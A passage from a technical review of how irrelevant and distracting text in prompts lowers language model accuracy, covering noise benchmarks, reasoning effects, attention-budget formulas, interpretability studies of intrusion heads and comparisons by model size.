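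A prompt with a lower noise share can be riskier than one with a higher share. In Mazuryk and colleagues' revised test, fourteen random passages (a 93% noise share) lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 0.2 points and Falcon3 7B's by 2.6 points. In Amiraz and colleagues' test, one strong distractor (a 50% noise share) lowered the same two models' scores by 8.7 and 10.8 points. Both studies drew on the same collection of Google questions, but they used different prompts, and the random passages always came before the right one. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the kind of noise mattered more than its share.

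*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a score for search results that takes this into account. It adds up the usefulness of the passages, subtracts a third of their total distracting effect, divides by the number of passages, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the right *One Piece* passage has a usefulness of 1, the score before conversion is 0.50 with the weak distractor and 0.33 with the strong one.

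## Reasoning models and frontier models given irrelevant text

Two studies from 2026 tested stronger models than most of the distractor experiments, and their results seem to conflict. In one, distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. In the other, 10,000 tokens of meaningless words changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, although individual answers changed in both directions. Differences in the studies' noise, models, tasks and averaging methods explain much of the conflict. Nearly all the figures measure accuracy, so they reflect omissions, refusals and miscalculations as well as hallucinations.

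### Seven reasoning models on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark that combines 11 existing datasets. Three test question answering over documents, three test mathematics, science and logic, three test for social bias and other unwanted tendencies, and two test tool use in retail and airline tasks. The paper also proposes a training reward for finding the useful text.

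The researchers asked each of 2,766 questions four ways: in its usual form, with random documents, with unrelated chatbot conversations, and with distractors. The distractors for the document questions came from the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others, and a filter removed any of these that changed or revealed the answer. All seven models tested were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

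| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Distractors | Fall with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% |
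| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% |

Every model scored lower under every kind of noise. A high score without noise didn't guarantee robustness. gpt-oss-120b scored almost six points below Gemini 2.5 Pro without noise but two points above it with distractors.

These averages exaggerate the losses because they are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The 81% fall comes mostly from the retail tool-use test, where the 8B model's score dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary mean of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary mean falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or 29%, which is still a large loss.

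On most datasets, each score is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, with eight attempts as the default. A model that answers a question correctly only 30% of the time would still score 94% on it with eight attempts, so a large fall means the model rarely reached the right answer at all. The tool-use tests instead require every attempt to succeed, which may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro's retail score fell so far, from 74.8 to 25.2.

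On the three document datasets, which are the closest to RAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean score depended heavily on the kind of noise. It was 79.0 with clean prompts, 77.0 with random documents, 77.5 with random chat and 44.8 with distractors. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern on one of these datasets, where its score fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents but only to 63.3 with distractors.

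The paper also concludes that random text is enough to make models give biased answers. But the two examples it cites come from the distractor condition, where scores on a social bias test fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, those scores fell only to 90.0 and 87.0.

### Agents and uncertainty

The researchers also tested the models as agents that could use tools, such as a retriever and a calculator, over several steps. The agents did better than the plain models on clean prompts but worse under all three kinds of noise. The researchers attribute the worse results to agents treating whatever a tool returns as evidence, carrying conclusions drawn from a distractor into later steps, and then searching again based on those conclusions. A similar failure occurred in the *Minecraft* test, where further searching led a model to replace a correct refusal with an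 answer about the wrong creature.

In a separate test, the models' uncertainty rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of distractors from zero to ten. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over several. Higher entropy makes the answer more likely to change from one run to the next, but it doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, since a model that splits the probability between two names may still produce the right one.

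### Stable averages and unstable answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000 tokens of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (questions about single facts). The invented words could not be mistaken for evidence, and the questions came without supporting documents, so the models had to answer from memory and reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether irrelevant text disturbs an answer, but not whether a model can find evidence among irrelevant text.

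The researchers asked each question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them. For question *i*, the change Δᵢ is the accuracy with the added text minus the accuracy without it. They then calculated two measures over all N questions:

- **Instability:** (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|, the average size of the change, whether it helps or hurts.
- **Worst-tail degradation:** the average loss among the 10% of questions that lose the most.

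Suppose a test has 100 questions. The added text makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, and the other 90 stay the same. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 10%. Worst-tail degradation is 50%, because five of the ten worst-affected questions went from correct to wrong and the rest didn't get worse.

A model's answers vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same, so both measures would be positive even if the added text had no effect. The researchers estimated this variation from the answers without added text and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced instability from 4.6% to 2.4% and worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%.

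The table gives the corrected ranges across the four benchmarks. The models ran with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be switched off.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 points | 1.4–4.9% | 4.3–12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3–6.2% | 7.4–26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0–5.6% | 5.4–22.7% |
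| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2–6.9% | 4.2–27.4% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5–6.6% | 15.6–22.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7–11.3% | 12.2–53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8–3.6% | 3.3–15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1–13.6% | 10.6–34.4% |

Some averages did change, with DeepSeek V4 Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA. The lowest instability figures mostly come from Humanity's Last Exam, where no model scored above 13%, so there were few correct answers to lose.

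Each model's changes were repeatable, but different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a developer can't find one model's risky questions by testing another. Models tended to change more on questions where they were already uncertain, but that uncertainty didn't predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. As the text got longer, GPT-5.4's worst losses kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after about 100 tokens.

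### Which errors appeared and disappeared

To classify the errors, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20%. On SimpleQA, factual hallucinations made up 97.9% of the errors that the added invented words corrected and 96.0% of those they introduced. For example, when asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool without the invented words and wrongly answered Napoli with them.

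Hallucination here means a false statement about the world, since the prompt contained no documents that could have supported an answer. The percentages are shares of the errors on a test with only factual questions, so high values are expected and don't mean that hallucination became more common. With the added text, GPT-5.4's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 0.4 points, and its instability was only 2.3%.

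The types of error differed on other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that the irrelevant text introduced were miscalculations. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 reached 11 + 9 but gave the sum as 19.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Random documents lowered its score by 2.9 points in NoisyBench, and invented words lowered it by 2.1 points in the July study. These drops are similar, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different reasoning settings and scoring rules. In NoisyBench, distractors lowered the model's GPQA score by 5.0 points, and random chat lowered it by 12.3. Its overall average fell much further because of other tasks, such as retail tool use, where distractors cut its score from 67.8 to 25.4.

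Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.4 points on GPQA with random documents, far more than gpt-oss-120b. The July study didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NoisyBench didn't include GPT-5.5, so neither study shows how much of the difference between their results comes from newer models being more robust.

Earlier conversation may be more disruptive than unrelated documents. Random chat lowered the NoisyBench average more than random documents did for four of the seven models. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was more unstable after 20 unrelated questions and answers than after random web pages or invented words. They suggest that the questions and answers disturb the model more because they have the same format as the task.

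Invented words should have a distracting effect close to zero because they don't suggest any answer. Noise that suggests a rival answer can do more damage. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on problems surrounded by other problems. Very similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogy puzzles, where each distractor suggested a competing rule. They did not lower accuracy when the model had to follow a chain of events, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

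The harm from irrelevant text also depends on whether the prompt contains the evidence. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions about facts such as California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. To questions that a model answered correctly with no text, they added a true statement about something else, such as the wage a year later. The models switched to that statement's value in 29.3% of cases when it was the only text added, but in only 0.9% when the prompt also included the right passage.

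When a false statement gave the same wrong value for the correct date, the models answered with that value in 75.4% of cases if the statement appeared alone and in 21.0% if it appeared beside the right passage. Unlike the accuracy figures, these rates count only that specific wrong answer. Giving this answer is a hallucination only when the prompt contains the true statement instead, because the false statement supports the answer.

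With the right passage in the prompt, distractors harmed these models' answers much less than in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues, where a strong distractor lowered scores by 9.4 points on average. One likely reason is that each passage in *MisleadQA* is a single claim that states its date, place or subject. Even so, when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether the true but inapplicable statements applied to the question, the models recognized the mismatch only 62.4% of the time.

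### Whether more reasoning helps

In *Lost in the Noise*, models reasoned longer and answered less accurately as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning apparently came from checking plausible text rather than reading more text. The paper calls the link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy inverse scaling, meaning that more computation makes the results worse. But the evidence is a correlation. A confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case cutting the reasoning short wouldn't help. The researchers used high reasoning effort wherever a model offered the setting, so they didn't test whether less reasoning would improve accuracy.

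Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort and found that some reasoning helped. On MMLU-Pro, moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, using about 120 to 130 reasoning tokens per question. Its average loss from the invented words also fell from 2.1 points to 0.6. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few miscalculations but still misread questions and applied wrong rules.

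Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step had a similar effect. Worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. Working through a problem lets a model catch arithmetic mistakes, but it helps less with recalling facts, such as which football team came second.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found that reasoning gave no clear protection against irrelevant text that looks relevant. The experiment tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, adding a passage to each problem that seemed to matter but didn't affect the solution. The passages, with a median length of 37 words, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

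| Type of model | Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason but doesn't by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu bases that conclusion on the losses in points, which don't differ significantly between the groups. The relative losses in the last column, calculated from the published accuracies, are less discouraging. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while models with no reasoning mode lost nearly a third. But the groups contain different models, so the gap may reflect general ability rather than reasoning.

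Unlike in NoisyBench, the irrelevant passage didn't lead to longer reasoning. With the passage, models that reason by default gave slightly less consistent answers across five runs, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent but got more answers wrong. Repeating a question is therefore a little more likely to expose an error in a reasoning model. The reasoning a model shows is a poor warning sign, because the final answer followed from it about as often with the passage as without.

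The strongest evidence that reasoning can do harm comes from one model in U-NIAH. In the test with fifteen course names hidden inside longer passages, U-NIAH compared reading the whole document with reading retrieved chunks. The next table shows average scores out of 10 when the surrounding text was about the magic school. Each range covers documents of up to 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Whole document | Retrieved chunks |
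|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 9.3–9.7 | 5.7–6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, non-reasoning | 7.9–8.5 | 7.7–8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, non-reasoning | 6.8–7.1 | 7.9–9.4 |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 8.8–9.6 | 9.1–9.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models when given whole documents but lowest when given retrieved chunks. Missing evidence is probably not the cause, since GPT-4o-mini scored up to 9.4 with the same retrieval method. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by only about a point or less when the text around the course names came from unrelated essays. The researchers suggest that retrieval concentrates the distractors and that the model reasons about them too much.

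The paper extends this conclusion to reasoning models in general and names o3-mini as a second example, but its scores don't support that. The model did better with retrieval in seven of eight comparisons across both kinds of surrounding text and all document lengths. The scores also come from a single question.

Some reasoning evidently makes a model less susceptible to meaningless text. How it changes a model's response to distractors is still unclear, because none of these four studies varied one model's reasoning effort on prompts with distractors.

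### More recent tests

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested newer models on questions about networks of linked items in very long prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. This 11-point decline wasn't statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a smaller one.

The kind of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text, also had no obvious effect on accuracy. The paper calls these fillers distractors, but they differ in format and source, not in how strongly they suggest a wrong answer, so the result is compatible with the large accuracy losses from distractors in NoisyBench.

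*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found that neither the number of distractors nor the position of the right passage significantly affected GPT-5.4-mini at high reasoning effort. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems and found smaller losses for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 at high effort and DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode than for other models. For Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, 600 tokens of placeholder text did little harm, so the rules themselves caused most of the decline.

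Reasoning models vary in how well they handle irrelevant rules. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the 20B version of gpt-oss solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while the accuracy of a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

*TRIO* (2026) reports a more extreme result for Search-R1, a reasoning model trained to use search. Its exact-match score on MuSiQue fell from 15.3% when noise replaced one of its five retrieved chunks to 1.4% when noise replaced three. On a second dataset, the score fell only from 19.2% to 16.0%. The 1.4% could be a typo, since 14.4% would be in line with the other methods, but the paper treats the drop as real. Part of the decline may also come from losing evidence in the replaced chunks.

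None of these studies measured how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 responds to irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues used both models, but only to prepare and screen their questions.

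## How irrelevant text changes the model's computation

Researchers who have looked inside language models describe two effects of irrelevant text. Irrelevant tokens take attention away from useful ones, and words from the irrelevant text become more likely to appear in the answer. Either effect can weaken a model's support for the right answer without changing what it writes. The figures below measure attention, support or accuracy, not hallucination rates.

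### Attention as a fixed budget

A language model processes text in layers, each with a step called attention that draws information from earlier tokens. Attention scores every earlier token against the current one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in total. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a final score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

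Because the weights add up to 100%, any attention that goes to noise is lost to the evidence. A simplified case shows how much. Suppose a share *n* of the tokens is noise, all noise tokens have the same score, and every relevant token scores higher by *d*. Softmax makes each weight proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score, so a noise token gets e^(−*d*) times the weight of a relevant one. The relevant tokens' total weight is then proportional to 1 − *n*, and the noise's total to *n* · e^(−*d*). This gives:

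Attention on relevant text = (1 − *n*) / ((1 − *n*) + *n* · e^(−*d*))

The next table uses made-up values of *d*, with the smaller one standing for noise that closely resembles the evidence.

| Noise share | Attention on relevant text, *d* = 5 | Attention on relevant text, *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 99% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 65% |
| 90% | 94% | 45% |
| 97% | 82% | 19% |
| 99% | 60% | 7% |

If errors increase as the evidence loses attention, harm should grow sharply at extreme noise shares, and it should start earlier when the noise resembles the evidence. With *d* = 5, the noise takes half of the attention only when it outnumbers relevant tokens by about 148 to 1. With *d* = 2, a ratio of about 7 to 1 is enough. The curve is smooth and has no jump at 44% or 97%, the two cut-offs in U-NIAH.

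According to the formula, if the noise share rose from 44% to 97%, *d* would have to increase by 3.7 to keep attention on the evidence constant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states more generally that the score advantage of a single relevant token has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Forde (2026), in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport*, derived the same formula and tested it in a small network that had to recall eight stored facts. As inputs grew from 128 to 8,192 to 262,144 tokens, the relevant tokens' share of a softmax budget fell from 99.2% to 67.3% to 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 84.0% to 3.5%. If each fact counts as one relevant token, solving the formula for *d* gives between 7.5 and 7.8 at all three lengths, so a constant *d* describes this network well.

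### What the formula leaves out

In a real language model, *d* may shrink as noise accumulates. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to pick out the document that answers a question, then measured attention in the six heads of one layer that carried the signal. The right document received 82% of the attention among 500 documents, 10% among 2,500 and 0.2% among 10,000.

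The ratio of attention on the right document to attention on all the others combined fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents explains only a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others. If each document counts as one unit in the formula, *d* fell from about 7.8 to 2.9. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model was trained on only 256 documents at a time and was given far more here.

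The model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents but 0.2% of the time from 10,000. Its wrong picks varied with the question, and the layer's output came mostly from the content of wrong documents. When Gollapudi and colleagues let only the 256 best-scoring documents into the later layers, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to 18.8%, which supports the view that lost attention caused much of the failure.

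The formula also ignores attention that goes to neither evidence nor noise. Models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those tokens are, and they favor the start and end over the middle. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context.

Attention lost to noise tokens doesn't always harm the final prediction. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can remove what those tokens contributed and rescale the rest. The formula also describes only a single head, and other heads may still attend to the evidence. It is based on token counts, while the noise share is measured in chunks.

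### Counting only the distractors that compete

The least realistic assumption is that all noise has the same score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats scores as varying at random, so the greatest danger comes from the highest-scoring distractor. It defines the effective number of distractors as the number whose scores have a real chance of coming close to the evidence's score.

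Suppose each effective distractor has a 1% chance of scoring high enough to take over the attention. The chance that none does is 90% with ten distractors, 37% with a hundred and 5% with three hundred. A passage that has no chance of scoring that high doesn't add to the risk, however long it is. This would explain why thousands of tokens of unrelated text can do less harm than one strong distractor.

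The researchers prove that if scores are independent and normally distributed, accuracy falls to the level of guessing as the effective number of distractors grows, unless the evidence's score lead over them grows too. In two small open models, the scores were neither exactly independent nor exactly normal. In Llama 3 8B, however, the highest distractor score was on average within 7% of the predicted value.

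To separate the kind of noise from its amount, one experiment kept the noise share at 99.7% in every condition. Models were given 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked a question that only one record answered, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?"

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
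| The same sentence about clearly different characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| The same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

The last row is surprising because records about Robert or Renly Baratheon's castle should be at least as confusing as records about clearly different characters. The Baratheon records share both the sentence and the surname with the right record. The researchers suggest that the first name was enough to tell the records apart, but that doesn't explain why a shared surname would make the task easier.

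Chance might explain the difference between Claude's results in the third and fourth conditions. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, which left 36 answers in the third condition and 32 in the fourth. Claude made four errors in the third and none in the fourth, and the difference isn't statistically significant. GPT-4.1 made two errors in 60 answers in the third condition and one in 60 in the fourth. The characters are also famous, so the models may have known some of the castles already. Still, Claude's drop in accuracy in the third condition fits the earlier evidence that the kind of noise matters.

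In another test, the researchers hid a secret code among 50 other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B for it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% when one of the other sentences was a decoy with the same wording but a different number, to 33% with two decoys and to 7% with five. These drops don't necessarily show strong interference, because nothing in the prompt marked which code was the true one. Choosing at random among the true code and the decoys would have scored 50%, 33% and 17%. When the researchers labeled the decoys as something else, such as a "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%.

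Very long prompts reduced accuracy less than the simple formula would suggest. GPT-4.1 answered 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two supporting paragraphs in the prompt. Prompts of 4,000 tokens also contained about 27 other paragraphs, and prompts of 512,000 tokens contained about 3,700. With *d* = 5 and each paragraph treated as one unit, attention on the evidence would fall from 92% to 7%, but accuracy fell only from 66% to 57%. Some correct answers may have come from memory, since models can answer many HotpotQA questions without any supporting text.

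### How "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

Attention measurements show where a model draws information from, but not how that information changes the answer. To study this, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put another sentence before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit for the next word, "Berlin".

| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
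|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" cuts its odds against any word whose logit stays the same to a third, and a drop of 2.3 cuts them to a tenth. The sentence about simulations doesn't suggest another city, but it lowered the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich.

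Averaged over many factual questions, adding a short unrelated statement to the prompt lowered the right answer's logit by about 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models tested and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding an unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

As a model processes the word "Germany", its layers add associated information. The sentence about computers left this information effectively unchanged. The layers also added associated information to "Computers", even though it isn't needed to answer the question.

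Some attention heads then copied content from the irrelevant sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To confirm that this was copying, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with another word's information and kept the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted toward the new word.

This kind of copying can make words from the prompt more likely to appear in the output. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found it even with a single random word, such as "Promotion". The word's probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though from a very low level. According to *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the effect is weaker in larger models.

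Some heads largely ignored the irrelevant sentence. Heads in the middle layers that pick out stated answers gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler, compared with 19 to 27% for an answer in the expected kind of sentence. Support for "Berlin" can therefore fall even when the model correctly treats a sentence about computers as not naming a capital.

### The heads that carry the interference

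To find where the support was lost, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer, then averaging over many prompts. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. None of the top 20 in Llama 3.1 8B was among the 36 heads that *Llama See, Llama Do* had linked to contextual entrainment for questions about capitals.

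Without the irrelevant sentence, these heads attended mainly to the question and the first token of the prompt. With it, they moved part of that attention to the irrelevant words, and their output favored "Computers" more and "Berlin" less. Most of the drop in support for "Berlin" came from weaker contributions by the question, and the content copied from the irrelevant words contributed almost nothing to it directly. This is expected because each head's attention weights have a fixed total, so more attention to some words leaves less for others. However, the researchers don't show that the shift in attention explains the whole drop.

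Replacing the top 20 heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered only 18 to 24% of the lost support in Llama and Mistral, so most of the interference in those models came from outside these heads.

In a practical test, the researchers chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that help retrieve evidence. At the last position, they blocked the chosen heads from attending to the supplied context, so they attended to the question instead. The researchers chose the heads once, using factual questions, and reused them on two sets of arithmetic problems, on HotpotQA, and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Averaged over these four tasks, this masking recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only 31%.

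The average is somewhat uncertain because recovery on PubMedQA is 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to 52%. On HotpotQA, the task closest to RAG, the benefit also depended heavily on the amount of noise. The next table shows the four models' average accuracy, with the two supporting passages always in the prompt.

| Irrelevant passages added | Noise share | Accuracy without the mask | Accuracy with ten heads masked |
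|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63.5% | not reported for all models |
| 4 | 67% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 75% | 25.0% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 20.5% | 48.8% |

The mask barely changed accuracy with four irrelevant passages but more than doubled it with eight. Oddly, the masked models were more accurate with eight irrelevant passages than with four. The masked and unmasked scores may not cover the same questions. All the individual unmasked scores are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 questions, but many of the masked scores are not.

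The mask can also deprive a model of useful information, because it blocks the chosen heads from all of the context, not just the irrelevant part. When a factual prompt contained both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence, masking 20 such heads made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

A more drastic intervention recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy by replacing the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the noise. The researchers made the replacement at layer 30 of Llama's 32, where the clean state probably contains most of the answer already, so the recovery is less impressive. The intervention also requires a copy of the prompt without the noise, which a real system wouldn't have.

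The researchers traced the pathway in five base models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Base models are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or decline to answer. The factual questions also tested the models' memory, whereas in RAG the answer should come from the retrieved documents.

### From lost support to a wrong answer

Irrelevant text can weaken a model's preference for the right answer without causing a hallucination. In the questions about capitals in *Llama See, Llama Do*, a distracting sentence moved the wrong word from an average rank of about 1,757 to about 38 among the model's candidates for the next word. The right answer still ranked first, but its average lead over the wrong word shrank from 10.8 to 7.7 logits, which left it about 2,000 times as likely as the wrong word.

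The answer changes only when a competing word becomes more probable than the right one. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Stochastic Chameleons* by placing unrelated facts before questions. Llama 3 8B answered "French" when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when the question followed a sentence saying that Honda produces the Honda Civic.

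The word "Japanese" appears nowhere in that prompt, so the model can't have copied it. The researchers propose that the model first works out what kind of answer the question needs (here, a language) and then chooses one based on a feature of the wrong subject (here, Honda's home country). They checked 500 candidate answers that entered the model's top three only after they added the unrelated fact. Of these, 71% were the expected kind of answer and also reflected a recognizable feature of that fact.

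Inside the model, candidate answers from the question and from the unrelated fact gained support at the same time. In 1,000 cases where the model had answered with a candidate from the unrelated fact, blocking attention to that fact at two layers switched 465 answers back to a candidate from the question.

Accuracy doesn't reflect much of this competition. The unrelated facts lowered Llama's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed 38.3% of its answers. Many of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, since the model was wrong more than half the time even without the added text. It also wasn't instructed to decline, so when support for one answer fell, it gave another.

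## Small and large models compared

Larger models usually make fewer errors on noisy prompts than smaller ones and lose fewer percentage points of accuracy as the share of irrelevant text rises. But they still hallucinate, and hallucinations may make up a larger share of their errors. A model's training often matters as much as its size.

### Three ways to compare errors

A claim that large models handle noise better could mean that they make fewer errors overall, that their errors increase more slowly as noise grows, or that fewer of their errors are hallucinations. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The next table gives made-up error counts for two models that each answer 100 questions, with at most one error per answer.

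| | Small model, little noise | Small model, much noise | Large model, little noise | Large model, much noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 10 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Hallucinations | 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| All errors | 15 | 40 | 4 | 9 |
| Hallucinations as a share of errors | 33% | 25% | 50% | 67% |

When the prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text, the large model makes less than a quarter as many errors as the small one and hallucinates less often. But as the noise increases, the large model's hallucinations triple, while the small model's only double. Hallucinations then make up two-thirds of the large model's errors, so a reviewer who looked only for missing items would catch most of the small model's errors but only a third of the large model's.

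### Accuracy and cost in the 13-model study

The next table shows how the six open generative models tested by Caldas and de Souza performed as distractors replaced useful documents. The accuracy figures count all errors.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with no noise | Accuracy at 80% noise | Points lost | GPUs | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 91.6% | 60.2% | 31.4 | 1 | 4.5 |
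| Nous Hermes 2 | 7 billion | 95.8% | 74.2% | 21.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 93.3% | 60.5% | 32.9 | 1 | 5.3 |
| GPT4All | 13 billion | 86.5% | 57.8% | 28.7 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 95.3% | 80.4% | 14.9 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Nous Hermes 3 | 70 billion | 96.5% | 77.9% | 18.6 | 8 | 1.3 |

The four smaller models lost 28.7 points on average, and the two 70B models lost 16.8. The relative increases in error rate were much closer. The smaller models' average error rate rose from 8% to 37%, and the 70B models' rose from 4% to 21%, both roughly four- to fivefold. The large models made about half as many errors as the small ones with or without noise.

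Size did not reliably predict how well an individual model performed. GPT4All had the lowest accuracy of the six at every noise level, although it was larger than three of the others. The researchers write that it also degraded faster than those three, but their figures support this only in the comparison with Nous Hermes 2.

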